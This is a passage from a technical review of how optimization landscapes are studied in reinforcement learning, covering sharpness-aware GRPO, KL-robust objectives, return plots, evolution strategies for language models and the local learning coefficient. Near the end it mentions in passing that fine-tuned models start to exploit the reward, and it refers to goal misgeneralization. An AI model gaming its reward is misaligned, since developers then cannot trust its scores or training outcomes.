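*Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (Le, Ngo Van and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of sharpness that takes less compute. The highest loss within a small radius ρ of the current parameters is about the current loss plus ρ times the norm of the gradient, so the paper uses that norm as its measure of sharpness. Improbable tokens tend to produce large gradients, and the method gives tokens with low logits less weight in the update.

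Accuracy rose in all three areas tested. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from an average of 40.6% to 43.0% on mathematics and from 75% to 91% on logic puzzles. A 3-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching improved from 13.8% to 27.3%. The gradient norm also had fewer spikes during training.

These results support the token weights more than the sharpness explanation. A simpler rule that gives improbable tokens less weight, without referring to sharpness, reached 89% on the same logic puzzles. The gradient norm is also small for policies that hardly ever succeed. In the one-action example, it is 0.001 whether the policy answers A 99.9% or 0.1% of the time. Halving all the token weights would halve the norm without changing the policy or its return.

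The paper motivates the method with a generalization bound that includes a term proportional to the square root of the ratio of weights to training groups. With 3 billion weights and 10,000 groups, this term exceeds 1,000 unless the perturbations are larger than the weights, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a loss of ordinary size.

### Flatness over policies instead of weights

A spherical neighbourhood in weight space treats all directions alike, although some barely affect the policy's outputs. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the neighbourhood by those outputs, and seeks a policy for which every other policy within a given KL divergence also earns high reward. For small weight changes Δ, this neighbourhood is the set where ½ΔᵀFΔ is below the KL limit. The Fisher information matrix F therefore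 determines the shape of the neighbourhood, and the reward is the height of the landscape within it.

The worst policy in the neighbourhood shifts probability towards low-reward responses. This leads to the objective

−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)],

which approaches the ordinary expected reward as λ grows. With λ = 0.2, a policy that always earns 0.8 scores 0.8, while one that earns 1 in 80% of its responses and 0 in the rest scores only 0.32. For a small KL limit ρ, the worst-case loss of reward is about √(2ρ × variance of the reward). In the one-action example with ρ = 0.02, it is 0.08.

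With right-or-wrong rewards, the objective depends only on each prompt's success rate, so it has the same value for two policies that solve the prompt equally often. It does change how much each prompt counts. At λ = 2, a small gain in success rate counts about 1.6 times as much on a prompt the policy nearly always solves as on one it nearly always fails. This may build a safety margin on problems the policy can already solve.

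Sabbaghi and colleagues tested robustness by fine-tuning the models on other data and scoring new responses. Two models trained on mathematics started at 73% on a standard test. After further training on code, the GRPO model fell to 42.3% and the model trained with the robust objective at λ = 2 fell to 64.5%, though both ended with nearly the same coding score. The robust objective also preserved more of the models' refusals of harmful requests after fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics.

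The theory predicts the best λ from the KL limit. For the safety experiments, it predicts a range of 0.09 to 0.35, which includes the value that worked best, 0.2. But the derivation needs the KL divergence of a whole response, and the calculation uses the divergence per token. For a 100-token response, the correct divergence would be about 100 times as large and the predicted λ a tenth as large, so the formula is better treated as a rule of thumb.

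The paper also includes a run of GRPO with SAM, which predates *Flat-RLVR*'s claim to be the first use of SAM in language-model post-training. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the SAM model kept more of its safety reward than the GRPO model but less than the model trained with the robust objective. Because the scores came from new responses, this is direct evidence that SAM can make the return less sensitive to later weight changes, at least along the path this fine-tuning took.

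## Plots of return over weight space

The most direct way to see how the expected return varies around a policy is to change the weights, run the new policy and plot its return. This uses the reward itself instead of a surrogate and needs no derivatives. However, it takes many rollouts, and the plot depends on the chosen directions in weight space, the scale of the axes and the method for selecting actions.

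### Making a plot

A plot of return over weight space starts from weights w and two directions in that space, d₁ and d₂. Each point (a, b) on a grid corresponds to the weights w + a d₁ + b d₂, and the height of the surface there is the average return of fresh rollouts generated with those weights. With only one direction, the plot is a curve.

Random directions need rescaling. In a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative inputs with zero, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the outputs unchanged, but noise of a fixed size would then disturb the second layer much more than the first. Filter normalization, which Li, Xu and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018, corrects for this by scaling the noise added to each filter (the weights feeding one unit) to the filter's length.

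*Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) plotted 27 environments this way: 5 classic control problems, 10 simulated robots and 12 Atari games. Most plots had 31 × 31 points and used 200,000 environment steps per point, or 192 million steps per plot. The plot for Solaris, a game with sparse rewards, took 16.6 billion steps. The standard error averaged 0.7% of the mean return in CartPole, where the policy balances a pole, but 65% in Montezuma's Revenge, another game with sparse rewards.

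Many plots use far fewer rollouts. *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020) averages ten episodes per point. Given the variation Sullivan and colleagues measured for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, ten episodes would give a standard error of about a third of the mean. For a language model that succeeds about half the time, 1,000 responses per point give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. At 1,000 responses per point, a 31 × 31 grid would require 961,000 responses and a line of 21 points 21,000.

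Too few rollouts can make a smooth surface look rough. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) plotted the return of a simulated humanoid with different sample sizes. The surface looked jagged with 2,000 state-action pairs per point, roughly the number used for one update, but fairly smooth with 100,000.

### Directions and action sampling

A random direction in a space with d dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Its component along the gradient is typically 1/√d of its length, or about 1/84,000 for a model with 7 billion weights. Plots along random directions therefore show little of the slope and mostly show average curvature. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight changes the expected return, on average, by about ½σ² times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

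Plotting along the gradient shows the slope but requires a good gradient estimate. Ilyas and colleagues found that estimates from 2,000 state-action pairs were sometimes uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, with the gradient estimated from 10 million. The scale of each axis also matters when a plot combines a gradient direction with a random one. In their plots, one unit on the gradient axis was one training update, and one unit on the random axis was typically ten times as long.

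The way the policy chooses actions can change the shape of the surface. In the one-action example, sampling gives the smooth curve 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). If the policy always takes the more probable answer, the return jumps from 0 to 1 at w = 0. Sampling at a temperature T below 1, which divides w by T, gives a curve between these two. Its slope at w = 0 is 0.25/T, which rises from 0.25 at T = 1 to 2.5 at T = 0.1.

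Ahmed and colleagues reported in 2019 that more random policies had smoother return surfaces in some control environments. This smoothing could connect separate local optima and allow higher learning rates. But making a policy more random also changes its expected return, so a plot should use the sampling settings that the policy will use in practice.

Feedback probably smooths the surface too, since it lets a policy correct an early disturbance. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) compares policies to fixed sequences of motor commands in four simulated robots, for episodes of 1 to 20 seconds. The surfaces for fixed sequences became rougher or gained more peaks as episodes got longer, while those for policies had almost round optima.

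### Cliffs in control tasks and games

Ilyas and colleagues also compared the return with the surrogate objective, which is reliable only near the policy that generated the data, for PPO and TRPO, an earlier method that limits the KL divergence of each update. On the humanoid task, the two surfaces roughly agreed early in training, but later, updates that raised the surrogate often lowered the return. Using several orders of magnitude more samples largely fixed this for TRPO but not for PPO.

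Sullivan and colleagues looked for cliffs, where the return falls sharply a short distance along the gradient. They estimated each gradient from a million environment steps and scaled it to length 1. A checkpoint counted as a cliff if the return fell by at least half within a distance of 0.04 and the fall was at least a quarter of the range of returns in the plot. The second condition was meant to exclude drops caused by noise.

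To test whether cliffs affect training, they took 12 cliff checkpoints and 12 others and trained each for 2,048 more environment steps. They used PPO and A2C, a policy-gradient method without clipping, and measured returns over 1,000 episodes before and after. They repeated this ten times for each of eight combinations of learning rate and rollout length. The table shows the range of average changes in return across these combinations:

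| Method | Cliff checkpoints | Other checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | −8.5% to −0.3% | −0.3% to +4.4% |
| PPO | −0.2% to +0.1% | −0.4% to +0.4% |

The A2C results are good evidence that the cliffs are real. The PPO results are harder to interpret because PPO hardly changed the return at either kind of checkpoint, so it may have avoided the cliffs only because it barely changed the weights. The experiment also included learning rates as high as 0.5, so it does not show how often cliffs matter in well-tuned training.

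Rahn and colleagues (2023) examined how much the return varies after a single update in continuous control. Updating the same policy on different batches of data could produce a wide range of returns. Policies with similar average returns could also differ in how often the next update made them fail, which a plot of average return at the current weights would not show.

### When the return has no gradient

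A surface can look rough because of noise or, in some problems, because the exact expected return is not differentiable. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) shows how non-differentiability can arise when episodes never end and future costs are discounted by a factor γ per step.

In a chaotic system, two trajectories that start a tiny distance δ apart are roughly δe^(λt) apart after t steps, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Discounting multiplies the effect of this separation on the total cost by γᵗ. If λ is less than −log γ, the discounted separation shrinks over time and the total effect stays proportional to δ. If λ is greater, the discounted separation grows until the trajectories are as far apart as the system allows, which takes about log(1/δ)/λ steps. The remaining discounted cost difference is then proportional to δ^h, where h = −log γ/λ is less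 than 1. Dividing it by δ gives a ratio that grows without limit as δ shrinks, so the total cost has no finite slope.

A simplified version of one of their examples has a single weight b. The state s starts at 0 and becomes 2s + b at each step, up to a maximum of 1. The cost at each step is s, and γ is 0.9.

| b | Total discounted cost | Cost divided by b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | — |
| 1/1,024 | 3.92 | about 4,000 |
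| 1/1,048,576 | 1.37 | about 1.4 million |

Making b about a thousand times smaller reduces the cost by only 65%. A large Lyapunov exponent does not always produce a rough surface. If every state has the same cost, the surface is flat no matter how chaotic the system is.

A finite horizon restores differentiability if the dynamics, policy and costs are smooth, because the derivative is then a finite sum of terms, each a product of finitely many finite derivatives. But that derivative may be of little use. If we stop the example after 20 steps, the slope at b = 0 is about 159,000 and stays near that value only until b reaches about two millionths. If we stop after 100 steps, the slope at b = 0 is about 4 × 10²⁵.

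Wang and colleagues tested for roughness by adding noise of scale σ to the weights and measuring the variance of the return. On a differentiable surface with a nonzero slope, the variance is proportional to σ² when σ is small. The estimated exponent of σ was 1.98 for a pendulum but about 0.86 for the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum. Because they cut off the infinite sum of rewards in each return after 1,000 steps, these results show roughness at the scales tested but can't establish that the surface is fractal.

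Abrupt events can break smoothness even over a finite horizon. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) points out that ending an episode when a simulated humanoid falls adds discontinuities.

### Language models with bounded episodes

A language model that samples its tokens and has a length limit can produce only finitely many responses to a prompt, so its expected return is a finite sum. If the network's probabilities are smooth functions of the weights, so is this sum. The same holds for agents that use tools, even if a crash in the environment can abruptly change a trajectory's reward, because the weights affect expected return only through the token probabilities.

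The previous section's bound on changes in return also limits how steep the surface can be. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the slope in a direction u is at most ½√(uᵀFu), where F is the Fisher information of the whole trajectory. F is a sum of contributions from each token, so if the average contribution stays the same, making the trajectory 100 times as long makes this bound only 10 times as large. The slope in the chaotic example, by contrast, grows exponentially with length.

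This argument has exceptions. Always picking the most probable token makes the return jump, as in the one-action example. Discarding improbable tokens before sampling can do the same, and so can switching between expert subnetworks. A nearly deterministic policy can also have very large Fisher information, in which case the surface is smooth but still steep enough to look like a cliff.

### Evolution strategies as a probe

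Evolution strategies (ES) give some evidence about real language models. At each step the algorithm makes N copies of the model, adds random noise σεᵢ to the weights of copy i, and scores every copy. It then updates the original weights by

Δw = (η/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where η is the learning rate and Zᵢ is the copy's score after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters using only 30 copies per step. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million weights. Accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, was as follows:

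| Model | Before | PPO | Best GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES can work with so few copies only if their scores contain information about which direction improves the model. In the acrobot, the return varied erratically over steps of 10⁻⁷ times the estimated gradient. By contrast, the noise that ES adds to a 7-billion-parameter model at σ = 0.001 has a length of about 84, and the scores still contain that information. This suggests that the return surface is smoother than in chaotic control tasks, at least at that distance.

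Qiu and colleagues propose a different explanation, that the reward surface is jagged and ES smooths it. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes this smoothing precisely. ES estimates the gradient of the average return over a Gaussian cloud of nearby weights, so success requires only that this average has a useful slope.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) plotted a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on small Sudoku puzzles along a random direction. The plot was rough, with much of the variation occurring over distances far shorter than an ES perturbation. At least some of the fine-scale jumps occurred because the model always chose the most probable token. They also scored 300 random directions at several distances and found a broader trend, with directions that did well at one distance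 usually doing well at others.

They also found that, partway through training, all 30 copies could score below the original model while the model kept improving. For example, suppose the original scores 80% and the copies score between 67% and 73%. Random perturbations in a space with billions of dimensions have nearly equal lengths, so downward curvature lowers each copy's score by about the same amount, here 10 points. The remaining differences between the copies' scores still show which directions are better. Smaller perturbations produced more copies that scored above the original, but training progressed more slowly because fine-scale roughness obscured the slope.

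The surface also changed during training. Before fine-tuning, larger perturbations spread out the scores but hardly changed their average. After 500 steps, they consistently lowered the average. A plot made at the pretrained weights is therefore a poor guide to the surface around the final policy.

### What else could explain the success

Most directions may have little effect. Dailey and colleagues estimate that an ES update with 30 copies and 7 billion weights moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. They note that *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* finds the same random drift over whole training runs. Liang and colleagues propose that a few strongly curved directions account for most of the improvement. They inferred this partly from runs in which both ES and GRPO first improved and then got worse, but did not measure the Hessian. In their account,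 the model improves quickly along the curved directions, while noise slowly accumulates along the nearly flat ones.

Their other evidence is that the best of 30 random perturbations improved models of all sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. But the best perturbation was chosen and scored on the same questions, so it can appear to help without any real improvement. If each perturbation changed 10 of 100 answers, and each changed answer was as likely to become right as wrong, the best of 30 would still gain about 6 points on those questions.

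In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) chose the best 50 of 3,000 random perturbations of a 3-billion-parameter model and combined the perturbed models' answers by vote on separate test questions in school mathematics. Compared with the original model, 12.3% of the answers changed from wrong to right, and another 19.0% became acceptable only because the format improved. Random perturbations can therefore produce real improvements, but most of this gain came from formatting. Gan and Isola also found that larger models had a higher share of helpful perturbations, and that perturbations that helped on one task often hurt on others.

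The comparison with control tasks has other weaknesses. Dailey and colleagues scored each copy on 800 problems, which averages out many jumps, whereas a control experiment may use a single starting state. ES may also find unusually flat regions. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), ES-trained policies on small control and grid-world tasks tolerated perturbations 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO-trained policies did, depending on the threshold.

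None of these language-model experiments involved agents that act over many turns. If such agents get only a success-or-failure reward at the end, most copies may get the same score, which leaves ES with little to compare. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that training stalls when there are too few copies to give a usable signal, and that the number needed depends on how finely the reward distinguishes between responses.

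Wang and colleagues' variance test would be more direct. For an agent, we could perturb the weights at several noise scales, run many episodes with each perturbed policy, and subtract the variance due to rollout noise. This correction matters because, if the perturbed policies' true success rates differ by about 1 percentage point, rollout noise would contribute more variance than the weights even with 1,000 episodes per policy.

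### Critic-loss plots

To avoid the computation of new rollouts, some researchers plot the loss of the critic, or value network, on fixed states and targets, as in Liu's spacecraft plots. *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots this loss in the plane of the two directions that capture most of the critic's movement during training. Because the states and targets are fixed, the surface has no rollout noise.

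However, a low point on this surface means the critic fits those targets well, which it can do even if the policy is bad. *Adapting Critic Match Loss Landscape Visualization to Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the plotted loss also differs from the loss recorded during training, because training uses moving targets.

*A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a plot for the policy, made by varying the policy's weights and using a frozen critic to score the resulting actions in a fixed set of states. The score is closer to the expected return, but it ignores that a new policy would reach different states, and it depends on the critic being accurate. In a simulated walking task, Ilyas and colleagues found that a critic's predictions were off by about 50%, even though it fitted its training targets well. Using this plot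 with GRPO would require training a critic.

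## The learning coefficient with regret in place of loss

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a single number that takes into account every direction in weight space, whereas a plot of the return shows only one or two. It measures how quickly the volume of nearly equally good weights decreases as the allowed difference in performance shrinks. Elliott and colleagues extended the theory behind the LLC to regret, then tracked the LLC of a small agent during training. In November 2026 they revised the January version of their paper, tightening a condition after Edmund Lau found an error. Language-model training meets some of the revised conditions but not others.

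### A posterior over policies

Bayesian learning starts with a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over the weights, and multiplies it by the probability that each w gives to the data. In reinforcement learning the data are trajectories, and a good policy is one that earns a high return, whether or not it would predict those trajectories. Elliott and colleagues therefore replace the likelihood with exp(−cost), using a link between control and prediction that goes back to Kalman in 1960. The cost of a trajectory is its regret,

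g(τ) = V*(s₀) − r(τ),

where V*(s₀) is the best expected return that any policy can achieve from the starting state s₀.

Each trajectory comes from one policy, but the posterior has to score every policy. The estimate of regret therefore includes importance weights:

Gₙ(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τᵢ)/q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] g(τᵢ),

where wᵢ are the weights that generated trajectory τᵢ. The resulting distribution over weights is the Gibbs posterior:

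p(w) ∝ exp(−nβGₙ(w)) φ(w).

The constant β is an inverse temperature, and lowering it flattens the distribution. With β = 1 and 100 trajectories, a policy with an estimated regret of 0.1 gets e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times the weight of one with an estimated regret of 0.2. The weights are exponential because, within a broad family of update rules, only the exponential form gives the same answer whether we process two trajectories together or one after the other.

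### Data from many policies

The policy changes during a training run, so the trajectories do not all come from one distribution. The importance weights compensate for this. Suppose answer A has a regret of 0 and answer B a regret of 1, and we want to estimate the regret of a policy that answers B 10% of the time. If the data come from a policy that answers B half the time, each B counts 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If they come from a policy that answers B 20% of the time, each B counts 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Both weighted averages are 0.1, the correct regret, so we can pool the two sets of data.

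The theory also needs a central limit theorem for the noise in this average. The standard version assumes identically distributed terms, while Lyapunov's drops that assumption and requires instead that no small group of terms dominate the variance. Elliott and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the data-generating weights settle towards a fixed policy and that the importance-weighted regrets have bounded moments of order slightly above two. On long responses, the variance can be finite but still far too large for the average to be useful.

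The proof assumes that the limiting policy is not optimal. An optimal policy never produces a bad trajectory, so reweighting its data can't show how bad another policy is. The proof also treats the sequence of policies as fixed in advance, but in real training each policy depends on earlier trajectories, so the trajectories are not fully independent.

### The free-energy formula

The free energy of a region U in weight space measures how little of the posterior it holds:

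Fₙ(U) = −log ∫ exp(−nGₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, integrated over U.

For a small region around a local minimum w₀ of the regret, Elliott and colleagues prove that

Fₙ(U) = nGₙ(w₀) + λ log n + smaller terms,

where λ is the LLC at w₀. This has the same form as Watanabe's formula for supervised learning, with regret in place of loss.

When w₀ has zero regret, λ log n comes from the volume of weights with regret below 1/n. The factor exp(−nG(w)) is close to 1 where the regret is well below 1/n and close to 0 where it is well above, so the integral is roughly this volume. By the definition of the LLC, the volume shrinks like (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n. If w₀ has some regret, the integral also contains a factor of exp(−nGₙ(w₀)), which adds nGₙ(w₀) to the negative logarithm. The prior contributes only terms that do not grow with n.

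### When a better policy takes over

Suppose the regret has two local minima. The simple policy has a higher regret and a lower LLC, and the complex policy has a lower regret and a higher LLC. Write δG for the difference in regret and δλ for the difference in LLC, both positive. Subtracting the free energy of the complex policy's region from that of the simple policy's region gives

n δG − δλ log n.

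While this is negative, the simple policy's region holds more of the posterior. It reaches zero at the critical sample size n*, where

n*/log n* = δλ/δG.

In the grid experiment described below, the mean LLC estimates for the first two stages differ by 97.8. Dividing this difference by an illustrative regret gap of 0.05 gives a ratio of 1,956, so n* is about 19,300 trajectories. (The equation has another solution near n = 1, where the formula does not apply.) The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the free energy. The odds are even at n* and about 6,000 to 1 in favour of the complex policy with 1% more trajectories.

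The position of the switch is much less certain. The estimates for the second stage have a standard deviation of 47, and changing δλ by that much in either direction gives values of n* from about 9,000 to 30,000. The calculation also ignores the smaller terms in the formula, and a different prior can delay the switch or remove it.

With limited data, then, a Bayesian learner can favour a policy despite evidence that it is worse. Elliott and colleagues connect this to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a simpler goal than the intended one because both lead to similar rewards in training.

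### Three policies in a grid

The cheese grid from the first section has 11 × 11 cells. The policy controls a mouse, which moves up, down, left or right, and stays in place if it hits the outer wall. Reaching the cheese after T moves gives a reward of γ^(T−1) and ends the episode, so shorter paths get more. The cheese is in the top-left corner with probability 1 − α, and otherwise in a random cell. The mouse starts in a random cell.

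The policy is a convolutional network that takes the whole grid as input. Elliott and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE without a baseline. Each update used 9,600 rollouts of 64 steps, and a full run took about 8,100 updates. They varied α from 0.4 to 0.7 and γ from 0.97 to 0.99, with 14 or 15 random seeds per combination.

After a short random stage, the policies usually developed in this order:

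1. **Up or left.** The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it and the cheese are.
2. **Corner.** The mouse heads for the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if it lies on the way.
3. **Optimal.** The mouse takes a shortest path to the cheese.

A simpler corner policy that ignores the cheese also sometimes appeared. If the cheese is always in the corner (α = 0), the agent learns to go there even when the cheese is later somewhere else. If the cheese is always in a random cell (α = 1), the agent has no reason to favour the corner, and the intermediate policies do not appear. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7, training went directly from the up-or-left policy to the optimal one.

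For the LLC estimates, Elliott and colleagues trained 25 models with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, settings chosen because most runs showed both transitions. They estimated the LLC at six checkpoints in each stage:

| Policy | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Corner | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Optimal | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Regret fell sharply at each transition while the LLC rose, a pattern the paper calls "opposing staircases". In the second half of the optimal stage, the LLC estimate gradually fell, although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this fall as a sign that training found a simpler way to implement the same policy.

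They checked two simpler explanations. The length of the weight vector rose steadily throughout training, without the steps or late fall seen in the LLC estimate, so the estimate does not just reflect the size of the weights. In the 23 runs that passed through all three stages, the LLC rose by a different amount per unit of regret at the two transitions (p = 0.0001), so it is not a linear function of regret either.

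A further test used only states with the cheese in the corner. In these states, the corner policy and the optimal policy both have zero regret, so their returns can't distinguish them. The transition between them still often produced a spike in the LLC estimate or a sudden change in its slope. This suggests the LLC can reveal a change in how the network computes its actions before any change in return on those states. But these estimates varied much more, both within and between runs.

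### How the estimator works

The sampler starts at the trained weights w* and repeatedly applies

w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ∇G(w) + (w − w*)/σ²] + √ε × Gaussian noise.

The gradient pulls the weights towards lower regret, the second term pulls them back to w*, and the noise spreads them out. The LLC estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average regret of the sampled weights − regret at w*).

Elliott and colleagues use pSGLD, a preconditioned version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight to that weight's typical gradient. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses the same sampler for transformers trained on an ordinary loss. In tests on attention heads, *From Global to Local* (2025) found that preconditioning gave steadier LLC curves over a wider range of step sizes. The preconditioned sampler also failed visibly when the steps were too large, whereas plain SGLD could give plausible but wrong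 estimates.

The regret in the training curves is exact, but the sampler uses fresh rollouts from the current weights at each step. Reweighting rollouts from w* would give the same gradient on average, but usually with more noise. The sampler therefore resembles REINFORCE with added noise and a pull back to the starting point.

The settings differ widely from those used for supervised learning in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025):

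| Setting | Regret, grid agent | Loss, small transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chains | 5 | 8 |
| Steps per chain | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Batch per step | 4,800 new episodes | 1,024 sequences |
| nβ | 1,000 | 30 |
| Strength of the pull to w* (1/σ²) | 200 | 0.01 |

Estimating the learning coefficient at one checkpoint in the grid experiment therefore takes 144 million episodes and about five GPU hours. Training a model took about three hours on a slightly older GPU.

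### Is the estimate local?

The LLC is defined in the limit where the tolerance shrinks to zero. Dividing the estimate by nβ gives the average rise in regret among the sampled weights, which is 328.7/1,000, or 0.33, for the optimal policy. The best possible expected return in this grid is about 0.87, so the sampled policies lose more than a third of it on average. The estimates therefore measure how well a policy withstands fairly large disturbances, and may not match the limit in the theorem.

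The pull back to w* still allows large movements. On its own, it would let each weight vary with a standard deviation of 0.07. The network has about 197,000 weights, so a sample could end up about 31 away from w*, whose length is only 70 to 77.

Because regret is bounded, the LLC estimate can't exceed nβ times the return the policy can still lose. The up-or-left policy earns about 0.36 and the optimal policy 0.87, so some of the increase in the estimate could reflect a larger return. But the estimates rise almost twelvefold while the return rises less than threefold, so the larger return can't explain all of the increase.

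Repeating the estimate at several values of nβ would help. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) does this for supervised networks and extrapolates to the limit. A larger nβ reduces bias by keeping the samples closer to w*, but it adds noise because the sampler moves less. If nβ is too small, the sampler may cross into another basin. Lau and colleagues tested their estimator for supervised losses on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which the true learning coefficients are known. Elliott and colleagues report no comparable test for regret.

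### Environments that involve luck

The theorem requires that the regret g(τ) is never negative, meaning no possible trajectory has a higher return than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds in the grid because each move has only one possible outcome. Most random environments break the condition. If a booking tool fails at random 10% of the time, the best policy might have an expected return of 0.9, but a successful trajectory has a return of 1 and so a regret of −0.1.

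For example, suppose two slot machines each pay 1 half the time. Every policy is optimal, so the exact regret is zero at all weights and the LLC is 0. Now suppose we collect 10,000 pulls from a policy that picks each machine half the time. By chance, the values of nGₙ for "always use the left machine" and "always use the right machine" will typically differ by about 100. The complexity term grows only with log n, which is 9.2 here, so the posterior would concentrate on whichever machine happened to pay more.

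Single-response RLVR usually passes this test. Adding a token has only one outcome, and a deterministic checker always gives the same text the same reward, so no response can score higher than the best one. Training with a fixed reward model passes for the same reason. A KL penalty causes a different problem, because the theorem for decision problems assumes a fixed regret for each trajectory, but the penalty changes with the weights.

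The model must also be able to reach the optimal value. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) studies examples that GRPO fails to learn from a right-or-wrong reward. If no setting of the weights can solve such an example, this condition fails. Strictly, it fails even for solvable examples, because a softmax policy with finite weights gives wrong tokens some probability and can only approach zero regret. The grid network has the same limitation, and it also uses ReLU activations, whose kinks violate the theorem's smoothness assumption.

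The conditions can fail for agents even when every action has a predictable result. Suppose a file is in one of two folders, the agent can't tell which, and it has time to open only one. Each starting state has a policy that succeeds, so V* is 1. But no single policy succeeds from both, and the best achievable regret is 0.5. Fixing the random seed of a noisy tool creates the same problem, because V* is then the value of a policy that happens to make the right choices for that seed.

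### Policies that stop at partial success

A local minimum that is not a global one needs a further condition. For weights w near the minimum w₀, and any sampling policy w′, there must be a constant C such that

E[((q_w(τ) − q_w₀(τ)) g(τ)/q_w′(τ))²] ≤ C (G(w) − G(w₀)), with τ drawn from q_w′.

The left side measures the noise in a comparison of w with w₀ based on the data. The condition requires this noise to be zero wherever w and w₀ have the same regret.

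Language models often violate this. Suppose a policy gives the right answer A 50% of the time, the wrong answer B 30% of the time, and the wrong answer C 20% of the time. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from B to C leaves the regret unchanged, so the right side is zero. If the data come from the original policy, the left side is 0.1²/0.3 + 0.1²/0.2, or about 0.083. With 10,000 responses, this noise typically changes nGₙ by about 29, again more than log n. Almost any model that fails a prompt in more than one way can shift probability between its wrong answers.

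The condition concerns learning from a finite sample. If we replace Gₙ with the exact regret G, the free-energy formula holds at every local minimum, even where the condition fails. The sampler targets this exact version, so the LLC can still describe the geometry around a partly successful policy. But the formula for n* is then no longer guaranteed to hold, because it predicts which policy a learner with n noisy trajectories would favour.

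### The posterior is not gradient training

The Gibbs posterior covers all weights in a region at once. Gradient training follows one path, so it can miss a good region or get stuck on a plateau. Elliott and colleagues leave the relation between the posterior and training as an open problem. *Patterning* (2026) says the same link in supervised learning "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

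The grid experiment supports the predicted order of policies better than it supports the predicted timing. Elliott and colleagues suggest comparing n with the total number of trajectories used in training. In that case, 19,300 trajectories would be about two updates. Their results for all values of α and γ fit the line

updates before the corner policy = −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ),

with an R² of 0.993. At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, this gives about 990 updates, or 9.5 million trajectories. The illustrative regret gap does not explain the discrepancy. From the definitions of the two policies, the real gap is more than 0.1, which would bring n* below 9,000.

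The effect of α is also the opposite of what the formula suggests. The corner policy improves the return by about 0.18 when the cheese is in a random cell, but only by about 0.07 when it is in the corner. A higher α therefore widens the regret gap and should lower n*, unless it also changes the LLCs, but in the experiment it delayed the transition. The effect of γ matches the formula, since a lower γ makes wasted moves reduce the return more and made the transition happen earlier.

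Training also did not follow the exact gradient of the regret, because the REINFORCE update leaves out the factor γᵗ, which Nota and Thomas showed the discounted objective requires.

Fine-tuning a language model may not go through such distinct stages. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) analyses it in the "lazy" regime, where weights move so little that the network responds almost linearly to the changes. If that approximation holds, the directions that affect the output stay nearly the same throughout training, and a staircase in the LLC would be surprising. A pretrained model can already do much of what RLVR rewards, whereas the grid agent had to learn its behaviour from scratch.

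### Estimates away from a minimum

An LLC exists only at a local minimum. The code still returns a number elsewhere, but that number may not measure complexity. In the one-action example, a policy that answers A 80% of the time has a regret of 0.2, and the regret keeps falling as w increases. With the grid experiment's values for nβ and the pull to w*, the sampler would settle around weights that answer A about 87% of the time. The average regret would fall by 0.074, giving an LLC estimate of −74, although a true LLC is never negative. Making the pull 100 times as strong would still give a negative estimate, about −1.3.

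Elliott and colleagues warn that the sampler can train the model, and they choose their settings to avoid this. But they also report LLCs for policies that are probably not at local minima. When the mouse is in the top row, for instance, the up-or-left policy wastes half its moves. The network's input shows where the mouse is, so some small change in the weights would very likely make the policy choose left more often there without affecting other states, and this would lower the regret. The estimate of 28.4 is therefore best treated as an average response to disturbance on a plateau.

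The same difficulty arises with fine-tuned language models. Developers usually stop training while the gradient is still nonzero, often because the compute budget has run out or the model has started to exploit the reward. Running the sampler from that point would amount to continuing training with added noise.

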